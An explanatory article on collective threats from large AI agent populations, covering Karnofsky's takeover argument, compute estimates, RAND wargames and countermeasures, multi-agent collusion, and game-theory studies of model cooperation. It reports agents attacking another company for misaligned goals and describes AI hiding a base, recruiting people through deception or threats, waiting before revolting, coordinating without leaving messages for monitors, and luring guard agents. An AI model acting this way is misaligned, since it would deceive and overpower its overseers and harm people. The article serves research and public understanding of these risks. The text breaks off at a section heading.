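# Collective threats from large populations of AI agents, and the analogies used to describe them

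## Populations of AI agents and the idea of a collective threat

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. In 2026 the largest AI developers run thousands of agents at once, sometimes on a common task and with the ability to message one another. A collective threat is a danger that many agents pose together but none would pose alone. Some writers argue that a large enough population of agents, acting together, could overpower or displace human civilisation. The idea became widely known after July 2026, when agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Roughly 1,200 agents were involved and about 700 joined the attack itself, according to CBS News in *What is an "AI swarm"*.

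### Agents, instances and the problem of counting

Every AI agent runs on a model, which is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets by training. A developer can run many copies of the same weights. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own task and its own record of what it has done. Two instances of the same model start out alike but diverge because they receive different instructions and read different things. A population is a set of agents active at the same time that can affect one another or the same part of the world.

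A mathematical project from September 2026 illustrates how large populations of AI agents have become. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about ninety years mathematicians could not settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. OpenAI split its agents into groups whose members could write to one another, and the group that found the proof had "on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents". It reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started, and work on the problem involved 2.7 million messages.

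The same page credits the proof to "an internal OpenAI system", in the singular. Both descriptions are defensible. OpenAI gave some groups the versions of the problem that call for a proof of smoothness and other groups the versions that call for a disproof. Instances of a single model therefore worked towards opposite results, which is a reason to count them separately. Partway through, OpenAI moved its agents to a further trained version of the model. An agent in this usage can outlast the model it runs on, so a count of models would also be incomplete.

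In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) ask when a population of agents could grow by breaking into computers and starting more agents. They propose counting as one unit any active system that can help add more units. Machines, processes and individual requests to a model do not count as units. Copying a model's weights adds nothing to the population until the copy runs and can help add more units. A controller (an agent that hands out work) and its subagents count as one unit "when they act as one system".

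Suppose a firm runs fifty controllers, all on the same model, and each directs twenty subagents. The firm has one model, fifty units by Crawley and Tanaka's rule, and 1,050 instances. Which number matters depends on the question. The number of places where the firm's agents can act at once is 1,050. For a flaw in the weights, the relevant number is one, since every copy has the flaw. A headcount of agents given without its counting rule can therefore mislead by a factor of about twenty, even if the count is correct.

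The other large figure from 2026 comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports, from the company's own account, that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* also ties the number to the main internal platform, but Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts over 30,000 agents at the company. If the figure covers only the main platform, the company's total would also include any agents running elsewhere. These agents were a looser group than OpenAI's 10,000, which worked on one problem and shared their results as they went.

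In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. They base this on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips the industry can make, and note that slow data-centre construction could delay the hardware's use. The estimate covers only how many agents the chips could run. Agents spread over thousands of owners would form a single population only to the extent that they could reach one another or the same systems.

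### What makes a threat collective

One way to tell whether a danger is collective is to imagine switching off all the agents but one. If the danger remains, it comes from the ability of a single system. A model that could break into a power grid and shut it down by itself would be dangerous as one instance, and a thousand instances would only do it faster or in more places. The test also works if a group of agents is considered one system. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, told CBS News that a colony of bees may be better viewed as "having one single mind". Someone who took that view of a group of agents might say there was only ever one system to fear, but they could still check whether the harm needs many running copies by running fewer.

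A second kind of danger does need many copies, but people direct it. A swarm is a population of agents that divides work towards a shared goal, whether or not anyone told it to, and the goal can be perfectly innocent: CBS News gives the example of agents that fetch patient records and coordinate admissions in a hospital. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article that the journal *Science* published in January 2026, deal with swarms that political operators send out to manipulate opinion. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

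- keeps persistent identities and memory
- coordinates towards shared objectives while varying its tone and content
- adapts in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to human responses
- operates with minimal human oversight
- can work across platforms.

One operator might use AI agents to run thousands of fake personas. These would post the same claim in communities that have no contact with each other, worded the way each community talks, and readers would conclude that many people had independently come to agree. Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they posted near-identical material at the same time, the pattern that detection software generally looks for. Agents that write differently from one another and post at irregular hours would not show this pattern.

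How much harm this would do is uncertain, and Schroeder and colleagues call their pathways to harm conditional. Their main example of an earlier campaign suggests a modest effect. When the Russian Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter in 2016, one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues treat this as a sign of the limits of human labour, which AI would remove. The result is equally consistent with mass posting changing few minds, whether people or AI do it, although they can also point to laboratory studies in which language models shifted deep-seated beliefs.

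A political swarm serves a person's aim, so there is somebody to deter, prosecute or cut off from the platform. Writers who fear that a population of agents could overpower humanity have in mind harm that nobody ordered. The first threat could become the second if an operator started a swarm and later lost command of it. Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms whose members adapt locally and synchronise with a central node only from time to time. They think it possible that such a group would develop its own norms and abandon the constraints its makers built in.

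A third danger is a large number of unconnected failures, which can resemble a collective threat. If ten thousand agents with badly worded instructions each send an unauthorised email on the same day, the damage may be large, but each error could have happened without the other agents. The difference is hard to see in totals. Mint reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in the month. All of these might have been isolated errors. Finding out whether some were connected requires comparing what different agents did, and Anthropic says it designed its monitoring partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

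The agents' aims affect what could go wrong in a collective threat and what might prevent it. The agents may share a hostile aim, such as escaping human control, and help one another achieve it. This form most resembles a war or a revolt, and it requires many instances to have acquired the same bad goal.

Agents may instead share an aim that looks harmless and pursue it by harmful means. A group that wants only to score well on a test can do serious damage if the quickest way to do so is to break into someone else's computers. A developer who checked such agents for hatred of humanity would miss the danger, because they have none. Crawley and Tanaka interpret the Hugging Face attack as agents collectively pursuing misaligned intermediate goals (ones their developer did not intend and would not accept) to obtain rewards.

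Agents can also produce a harmful result together without sharing any aim. For example, thousands of people might each tell a personal assistant to secure an early appointment at the same clinic. Each assistant holds four or five slots until its owner decides, so the calendar fills up while the consulting rooms stand empty. No assistant has done anything that would have caused trouble alone. Unlike the harm from ten thousand bad emails, this harm comes from how the acts combine. The clinic needs a rule about how many slots anyone may hold, because correcting the agents one at a time would be a poor remedy.

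### Arguing by analogy

Nobody has seen a population of AI agents take control of a society, so much of the debate relies on comparisons with more familiar things. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Krueger speaks of bees. Such comparisons can be decorative, but they often serve as arguments. Paul Bartha describes the usual form of these arguments in his entry "Analogy and Analogical Reasoning" in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2013). A familiar thing, the source case, resembles the thing in question in certain known respects. The source case also has some further feature, so the thing in question probably has that feature or a similar one.

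The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), sorted the features of a source case into three groups, using billiard balls as a source case for gas molecules. The positive analogy consists of known similarities, such as the fact that both balls and molecules move and collide. The negative analogy consists of known differences, such as colour, which balls have and molecules lack. The neutral analogy consists of the features of billiard balls that nobody has yet found in molecules or ruled out. Someone who argues by analogy predicts that a feature in the neutral group will turn out to belong in the positive one.

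An argument from analogy needs more than a long list of similarities. Hesse and Bartha both look for a connection, within the source case, between the shared features and the further feature that the argument attributes to the new case. Billiard balls change direction because they collide, and molecules also collide, so it is reasonable to expect molecules to change direction. The fact that both come in large numbers would not support that conclusion. The argument fails if the shared features lack such a connection, or if something in the new case would prevent the result.

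Any comparison between AI systems and a country, a hive or an army raises three questions. Which of the shared features cause the feared outcome in the country, hive or army? Do AI systems differ in a way that would prevent that outcome or make it worse? What would people do if they took the comparison seriously, and would that work on software?

People often compare a population of agents to a workforce. Li and Bye, for example, calculate that agents could soon work more hours than all American knowledge workers combined. Agents, like workers, can split up a job and work on the parts at the same time, so the comparison supports conclusions about output when the work divides cleanly. It does not by itself show that a much larger workforce can solve much harder problems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes a project in which several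 thousand agents each examined the effect of one genetic change on mouse brain cells. They finished in 32 minutes. A single agent with the largest workload cited 11 scientific references, while the distributed agents cited more than 700. Experts who did not know which method had produced which report preferred the distributed one 75 per cent of the time.

On harder problems, however, a human organisation gains from having people who know different things. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, so a problem that defeats one may well defeat the rest. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, concludes from the experiments so far that extra agents add speed, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He admits that he has less data than he would like. The Navier–Stokes proof is an apparent counterexample, but the contribution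 of agent numbers is unknown because OpenAI used a new and much stronger model as well as 10,000 agents and reports no run with fewer. Nearly 100 agents were enough to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The workforce comparison can also understate what agents can do, because OpenAI in effect gave all its agents better minds in the middle of the project, which no employer can do for its staff.

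Firms keep employees in order by having managers check their work. Mint reports that at Anthropic, one automated monitor checks every agent action before it takes effect, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a human.

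## Whether AI systems could defeat humanity by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity even if none of them was more capable than a skilled person. He made the case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. By defeat he means that people "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". The argument rests on five premises:

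1. Developers can build an AI system with roughly human skills, able to do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer.
2. The hardware that trained the system can run a very large number of copies of it.
3. The copies could work together towards a common end.
4. They could obtain money, computers and a safe base before people stopped them.
5. Humanity's remaining advantages would not be enough to win.

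Earlier arguments that AI could defeat humanity usually assumed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a system that could out-plan everyone and invent decisive weapons. Karnofsky does not reject that argument, but his own requires only an enormous number of AI systems with ordinary competence.

Karnofsky also leaves aside why AI systems would attack. He supposes that "for some weird reason" people keep building systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and then considers what would happen. He still thinks the answer shifts the burden of proof. Very few things could end civilisation if they tried, so anyone about to build one should have to explain why it would be safe.

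A group's combined power is alarming only if there is some real prospect of the group using it. The world's electricity workers could bring down civilisation if they all agreed to, but few people worry about this, because the workers have no reason to do it and would find it very hard to organise. Karnofsky's argument is therefore best read as showing how much would be at stake if AI systems had a reason to act together and were able to organise.

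The argument that AI systems could defeat humanity by numbers assumes human-level skill, which they do not yet have in the sense the argument requires. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control without first becoming much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. That report came out in February, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Axios notes that agents have since behaved in ways that resemble the behavior people fear. Numbers do not make up for these missing skills, since a million copies of a system that cannot conceal its actions will be easier to catch than one.

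### How many copies could run

Training a model takes far more computing than running it for a moment. Once training ends, the same hardware is free to run copies, and a simple division gives their number:

copies for one year = computing used in training ÷ (computing per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the same amount of computing could run about 320 million copies for a year, which he rounds to 300 million. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. It could also run nearly four billion copies for a month.

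Both inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. Karnofsky assumes that such AI arrives around 2036, which is early by the report's standards. His figure for the computing needed to run it is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his figure for training is ten times the report's central estimate of what would be available by then. He says that using the central assumptions throughout would give more copies, because the system would arrive later and need a larger training run.

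The estimate is very different for a model that already exists. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and that the model uses 32 billion of its weights (the numbers set by training) to process each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token and running takes two, so training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A copy producing 50 tokens a second, which is an assumed speed, would need about 3.2 × 10¹² operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run about 30,000 copies for a year. This estimate, calculated here from Moonshot AI's figures, leaves out the later stages of training and the extra computation needed for long documents.

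| Inputs | Copies for one year |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's figures | 320 million |
| Karnofsky's figures, each copy ten times dearer to run | 32 million |
| Karnofsky's figures, a tenth of the training | 32 million |
| Karnofsky's figures, both changes | 3.2 million |
| Kimi K2, 50 tokens a second | 30,000 |
| Kimi K2, 5 tokens a second | 300,000 |
| Kimi K2, 500 tokens a second | 3,000 |

A tenfold change in any one input changes the answer tenfold, so the calculation can support only a rough order of magnitude. The ten-thousandfold gap between Karnofsky's figure and the one for Kimi K2 comes from differences in how much material the system is trained on and how fast each copy works. Model size doesn't affect the result, because a larger model needs proportionally more computing power both to train and to run. A reader of Karnofsky's essay made much the same point in 2022 and predicted that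 the number of copies would stop growing once developers ran short of text. Karnofsky's result requires a system with vastly longer training, relative to its size, than Kimi K2 had.

Hundreds of millions of copies are still possible. Developers have far more hardware than they use for any one training run, because they also have to serve customers. Li and Bye's estimate, which reaches that range, starts from chip production and does not depend on training costs. Their agents would have many owners, who would give them different instructions and watch them separately, whereas in Karnofsky's calculation a single developer suddenly has an enormous population on its own machines.

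### What speed adds

Speed and numbers are partly interchangeable. On the same hardware, a developer could run 320 million copies at human speed or roughly 32 million at ten times human speed, and the total work done would be about the same. Even at human speed, a copy that runs nonstop works more than four times as many hours as a full-time employee.

Having more workers differs from having faster ones when the steps of a job must be done in order. Suppose a project has a hundred steps, each taking a person a day and requiring the result of the step before. Hiring a million more people will not finish it in under a hundred days, but one worker who thinks ten times as fast will finish it in ten.

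In a conflict, the speed of AI systems would matter most while people were still deciding how to respond. If a government takes a week to agree on a response, a copy running at ten times human speed has had the equivalent of 1,680 hours to prepare for it, or 42 ordinary working weeks. It could use that time well for work done on computers, such as writing software, trading or composing messages. It would gain much less where it had to wait for physical processes, such as concrete hardening or machines being delivered to a factory.

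### Chips, electricity and the off switch

Copying a model is nearly free, but every running copy needs chips and power. Karnofsky expects the first copies to earn money, rent more hardware and research ways to use it more efficiently, until the population reaches billions. But renting only moves existing chips from one user to another. Once AI systems are competing for all the existing chips, further growth depends on better software or on new chips from factories that people run.

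People also own the buildings and can turn off the electricity. Karnofsky devotes an appendix to this objection. He accepts that if the hostility became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AI systems would therefore need what he calls a headquarters, property where they could run computers and build equipment undisturbed. He suggests they might recruit people through payment, deception, threats or promises of good treatment later, and have those people rent the premises. They could also take over a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. If they already operated military equipment, they might defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

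Until then, in his account, the systems would mostly behave well and wait. Isolated incidents would occur, but the world would go on using AI. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks on the government until they see a chance to succeed together. He also uses this comparison to answer those who expect clear warning signs, because people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly.

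Karnofsky claims that a fairly modest property could house a huge population, possibly underground. His own figures make this doubtful. Running 320 million copies at 10¹⁴ operations a second each takes 3.2 × 10²² operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws up to 700 watts. The copies would therefore need about 32 million chips and 22 gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. If each copy needed as little computation as Kimi K2, the total would fall to about 0.7 gigawatts, though in practice it would be higher because chips rarely work at their maximum rate. Even that is too much to hide in a basement. But a thousandth of the population, 320,000 copies, would need between 0.7 and 22 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre can supply.

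A secret base could hold a large organisation of AI copies but probably not a rival civilisation. Most of the copies would have to stay on machines that companies power because they believe the copies are working for them. The copies could keep using those machines only if people failed to notice what was happening, or noticed and were unable to act.

RAND, an American research organisation known for its national security work, has tried to find out whether governments could act. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and most of the others were analysts. The participants first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that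 uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

In every exercise, participants wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the United States could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk or how to work quickly enough with the companies that owned them. They also needed to know whether China or a rogue AI was responsible. They wanted to mobilise against China if it had launched the attack but needed its help to lock down networks if a rogue AI had, and they could not do both. Many thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible by the second stage. The scenario assumed that the AI had already spread, so the exercises provide evidence about how prepared officials are but little about how likely such a spread is.

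Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examined more drastic measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). One was to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics below. He estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to expose a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse. Ordinary buildings would weaken the pulse, other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack, and the loss of electricity could harm people more than the AI. Another measure was to shut down the internet, but this would cripple essential services and probably would not work completely, because the network has many alternative routes. He also considered releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue one, but this is speculative, and the hunter could itself escape control.

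Vermeer concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention the priority. His paper deals with an AI that has already spread around the world and can survive without human maintenance. It deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which would matter while the copies still ran on known machines. Switching the AI systems off is a strong defence at that early stage but becomes a weak one later, and Karnofsky's argument depends on the systems reaching the later stage unnoticed.

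### Bodies, maintenance and the difficulty of extinction

Karnofsky argues that AI systems could be dangerous even without bodies, because they could hire or persuade people, operate robots remotely and make money online. He asks readers to imagine a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, comparable in size to Earth's and growing fast, that tried to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He says people would be right to worry about that population, so they should worry about AI systems too.

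The comparison works for the harm that a large AI population could do from a distance, because the means (money, messages and software) are the same in both cases. It fails for defence, because the people on the other planet have their own farms, power stations and factories, all out of our reach, while the AI systems would depend on ours. A technician could unplug them, and if technicians merely stopped coming to work, nobody would replace the parts that wore out.

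Readers of the essay argued over how long that dependence would last. One said that an AI which killed everybody would need enough robots to run power stations, move fuel, gather materials and build more robots. He thought this would take at least many thousands of humanoid robots, and that a million would probably be enough. Another replied that the AI would not have to replace the whole economy at once. It could run on existing chips and salvaged parts, and thirty years would be soon enough to make its first new chip. The disagreement is mainly about robotics, and a larger number of AI copies does little to settle it, because the copies could design robots sooner but people or machines would still have to build the first ones.

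Under Karnofsky's definition of defeat, AI systems could defeat humanity while still needing human technicians, whom they could force or pay to keep working. Dependence on human labour is therefore a strong objection to the claim that AI systems could quickly exterminate humanity, but a much weaker objection to the claim that they could subjugate it.

RAND has studied human extinction, which would be harder for AI to bring about than defeat. For its report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer, who led the work, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. The collapse of society did not count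 as extinction, since a few thousand survivors might eventually restore the species. The researchers took three familiar dangers and looked for ways AI could use each to kill every human being.

The RAND team thought that some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and cold of a nuclear war, even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The team found a pandemic harder to dismiss, though a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Isolated communities would close themselves off, so the AI would have to find and kill the survivors. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

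The third danger was deliberate heating of the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but industry can make far more powerful greenhouse gases, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat and a possible disproof of the hypothesis. It also says AI's role is unclear, since people could in principle do the same without it.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed in any of these scenarios:

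- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail, though developers might someday build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Large numbers would help mainly with persuasion and concealment, where a million copies could deal with a million people at once. They would help much less with running chemical plants or surviving without maintenance, which depend on machines and materials.

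The RAND study covers only three dangers, mostly one at a time, and notes that an attacker might combine them. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI that first gained control over humanity would not need to overcome any resistance. It could order some people to make weapons and use them on the rest, and it would have no reason to hurry. This is plausible, but it assumes that the AI has already gained control. The RAND team studied whether an AI could exterminate people who were still free to resist, so its findings don't show how hard it would be to conquer them.

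*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) avoids some of this confusion by separating human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but can no longer influence the future. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival in scattered places would all fail. Karnofsky's case is much stronger for disempowerment, which doesn't require this explanation, because an AI population that controlled most of the economy and most weapons could disempower people without reaching every remote settlement.

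### Defenders with AI systems of their own

Governments and companies will have their own AI systems, and many of Karnofsky's readers thought this would produce a balance of power. Karnofsky answers that having these systems would not help if AI systems had different goals from humans and were willing to cooperate against humans. In that case, he writes, the important comparison is between the total number and resources of AI systems and those of humans.

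That comparison puts every AI system on the same side. If defenders could rely on nine out of ten systems, those systems would outnumber the rebels nine to one and have the same skills. The defenders would also own most of the hardware and power stations.

One of several readers who pressed the point expected companies to use AI to supervise their AI workers, and to do it fairly well, since companies want workers that follow instructions. Karnofsky replied that this assumes techniques for making AI reliable will succeed, which nobody should take for granted. The reader responded that his doubts had a different basis, because any method that let AI systems trust one another would probably also help people inspect them. Karnofsky had suggested in a footnote that AI systems might just exchange emails, so the reader asked what would stop a person from posing as an AI and asking about the plan.

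Another reader doubted that a hostile AI could safely wait. While it stayed quiet, developers would keep building newer and possibly stronger systems, any of which might strike first or defeat it later. But if it attacked early, it would not yet have a secure base. This objection weakens Karnofsky's picture of AIs that wait patiently before rebelling, unless the newer systems joined them.

Defenders could also make the targets harder to attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting critical infrastructure from even a superintelligent attacker. The same protection would also work against a hostile state or a company that used obedient AI to seize power. Participants in Smith and colleagues' exercises similarly prioritized secure communications, backup systems for essential services and a plan written before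 the crisis.

None of this helps much if the defending systems change sides. If a company guards its agents with other copies of the same model, the guards have the same flaws as the agents, and so do the defences a government buys from that company. Some readers thought that AI systems with different goals would fail to unite. Karnofsky replied that this was a separate question from the one his essay addressed, and that he would feel "extremely nervous" if it were his main reason for expecting to be safe.

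## Whether many AI systems would act together

Karnofsky's argument requires AI systems that are able to work together and willing to do so against people. Evidence that they can work together doesn't show that they would do so against people, so it helps to distinguish coordination, cooperation and collusion. Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another's to achieve something together, as drivers do when they all keep left. They cooperate when each passes up a chance to gain at another's expense and all end up better off. They collude when they coordinate against the interests or instructions of the people they work for.

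The title of a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, is roughly right about the skills involved. Agents that can divide up a programming job could probably divide up the work of a break-in. Whether they would attempt one depends on what they want and what they expect to happen if someone notices.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of groups of AI agents by what the agents want and what people want from them:

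- Miscoordination: the agents have the same goal but fail to fit their actions together.
- Conflict: the agents' goals partly differ, and they reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any.
- Collusion: the agents cooperate where people wanted them not to, for example in a market that depends on competition.

To show miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. For conflict, they cite a test of 15 models that had to share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the most advanced models, the resource survived only 54 per cent of the time. *Draining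 the Energy Commons* (2026), which deals with agents that overuse a shared energy supply, points out that testing each agent alone may not reveal such failures.

One example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began to use adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Where two stations competed, adopting the software raised profit margins by 28 per cent. This simple software benefited its owners at drivers' expense. A takeover would require a different kind of collusion, in which agents combine against their own operators. Such collusion would also undermine many proposed safety methods, which use one AI system to check another and work only if the two do not cooperate. Miscoordination and conflict among AI systems can do a lot of damage, but they would make a takeover harder.

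### Why copies might combine

Copies of one model have the same weights, so each can use what it would do itself as a good guide to what the others will do. They can exchange long messages in seconds. They may also be able to coordinate without messages, which would leave nothing for a monitor to intercept.

But being alike is not always an advantage. Two identical robots that meet in a corridor may both step to the same side, then both step back, and repeat this indefinitely. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) describes simulated particles, each controlled by a separate query to a language model. A particle could see its neighbours but had no memory and could not communicate. Particles moving in opposite directions along three lanes still sorted themselves into one-way lanes, because the model's choices were partly random. This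 was a simple kind of coordination that involved neither deception nor long-term planning.

Agents that can work together may still have a reason not to. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the one-shot version they play only once, so neither can punish the other later. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

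| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets one more point by defecting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

Suppose that B is an exact copy of A and has the same information. The two will choose alike, so either both get 2 or both get 1, and it seems that A should cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory supports it, because A's choice is evidence of what B will choose. Causal decision theory counts only what A's choice causes. A's choice does not cause B's, so on this theory A should defect even against an exact copy.

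The argument can also work for agents that are merely similar. Suppose B makes the same choice as A with probability *b* and otherwise defects. Cooperating then gives A an expected 2*b* points, while defecting always gives 1, so A should cooperate if *b* is above one half. If B instead makes the opposite choice with probability 1 − *b*, cooperating still gives an expected 2*b*, but defecting gives *b* + 3(1 − *b*), or 3 − 2*b*, so A should cooperate only if *b* is above three quarters.

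### How models play the game

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models reason this way. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and were told how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models went from always defecting at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at 100 per cent, and they began to cooperate every time somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent.

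The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 per cent similarity, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not control. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, in 70 per cent of trials, and never at 100 per cent. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Each decision had only ten trials, so the percentages are rough, but the differences between models are large.

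The models were also easy to mislead. In one condition, the researchers told the models that the similarity score came from die rolls or coin tosses. Only two of the five models in this part of the study recognised that such a score reveals nothing about how the other player will act, and even those two sometimes cooperated when it was 100 per cent. An outsider might therefore win an AI agent's cooperation just by claiming to resemble it. Investigators could use this tactic to infiltrate a group of colluding agents, and hostile agents could use it to win over the agents that guard a system.

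Cooperation can also be harder in large groups. Kundu and colleagues prove that if *n* players all reason from similarity, each player's payoff falls short of the payoff under the best shared strategy by at most 1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹ of the range of possible payoffs. When *b* is 0.99, the greatest possible loss is 1 per cent of the range for two players but 63 per cent for a hundred. The loss can be smaller, and in some games any similarity above one half is enough for everyone to cooperate. But in the experiments, too, cooperation was much harder to obtain with more than two players.

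Kundu and colleagues note that exact copies in their sense need the same model, the same surrounding software and the same instructions. Agents working on different tasks do not meet that condition. The dilemma also arises only if each agent cares about its own score. Two agents that want the same change in the world have no such conflict, so a shared goal would be a simpler route to joint action than reasoning about similarity. The game also does not test for collusion, because nobody outside it loses when the players cooperate. Such a test would need a person whom the players could harm by cooperating, and preferably an option to report the other player.

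Models from different developers differ more in their willingness to cooperate than in their general reasoning. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports on 25 models that played 38 games against one another and against fixed strategies. The models scored about equally well in games that required only coordination, but in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate.

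More reasoning does not always produce more cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played a one-shot game in groups of four where each player could contribute to a common pool. It cooperated 96 per cent of the time when it answered immediately. Asking it to reconsider its first answer made cooperation 57.7 per cent less likely, and asking it to reason step by step also reduced cooperation sharply. The two results are compatible, since reasoning favours cooperation when a model expects the others to reason the same way and defection when it considers only its own payoff.

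### What would keep agents apart

Deployed copies of a model work on different tasks, and one may negotiate for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller. How likely they are to share a bad goal depends on where the goal comes from. A goal that one copy picks up from something it reads during a job stays with that copy, but a goal from training may be in every copy.

Even agents that shared a goal would have to find one another. One of Karnofsky's readers suggested that a person could pose as an AI to uncover a plan to act together. An agent that replied to a message proposing disobedience would reveal itself if the message was a test.

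Developers could increase this risk by rewarding agents that report such messages. Suppose a plot needs 20 agents to keep quiet, and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. For a thousand agents it is practically zero. But copies of one model do not decide independently. If they all respond to a reward in the same way, a thousand are about as likely to keep a secret as one. There is therefore much more reason to expect informers in a mixed group of models than among copies of a single one.

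### Drexler's argument for diverse systems

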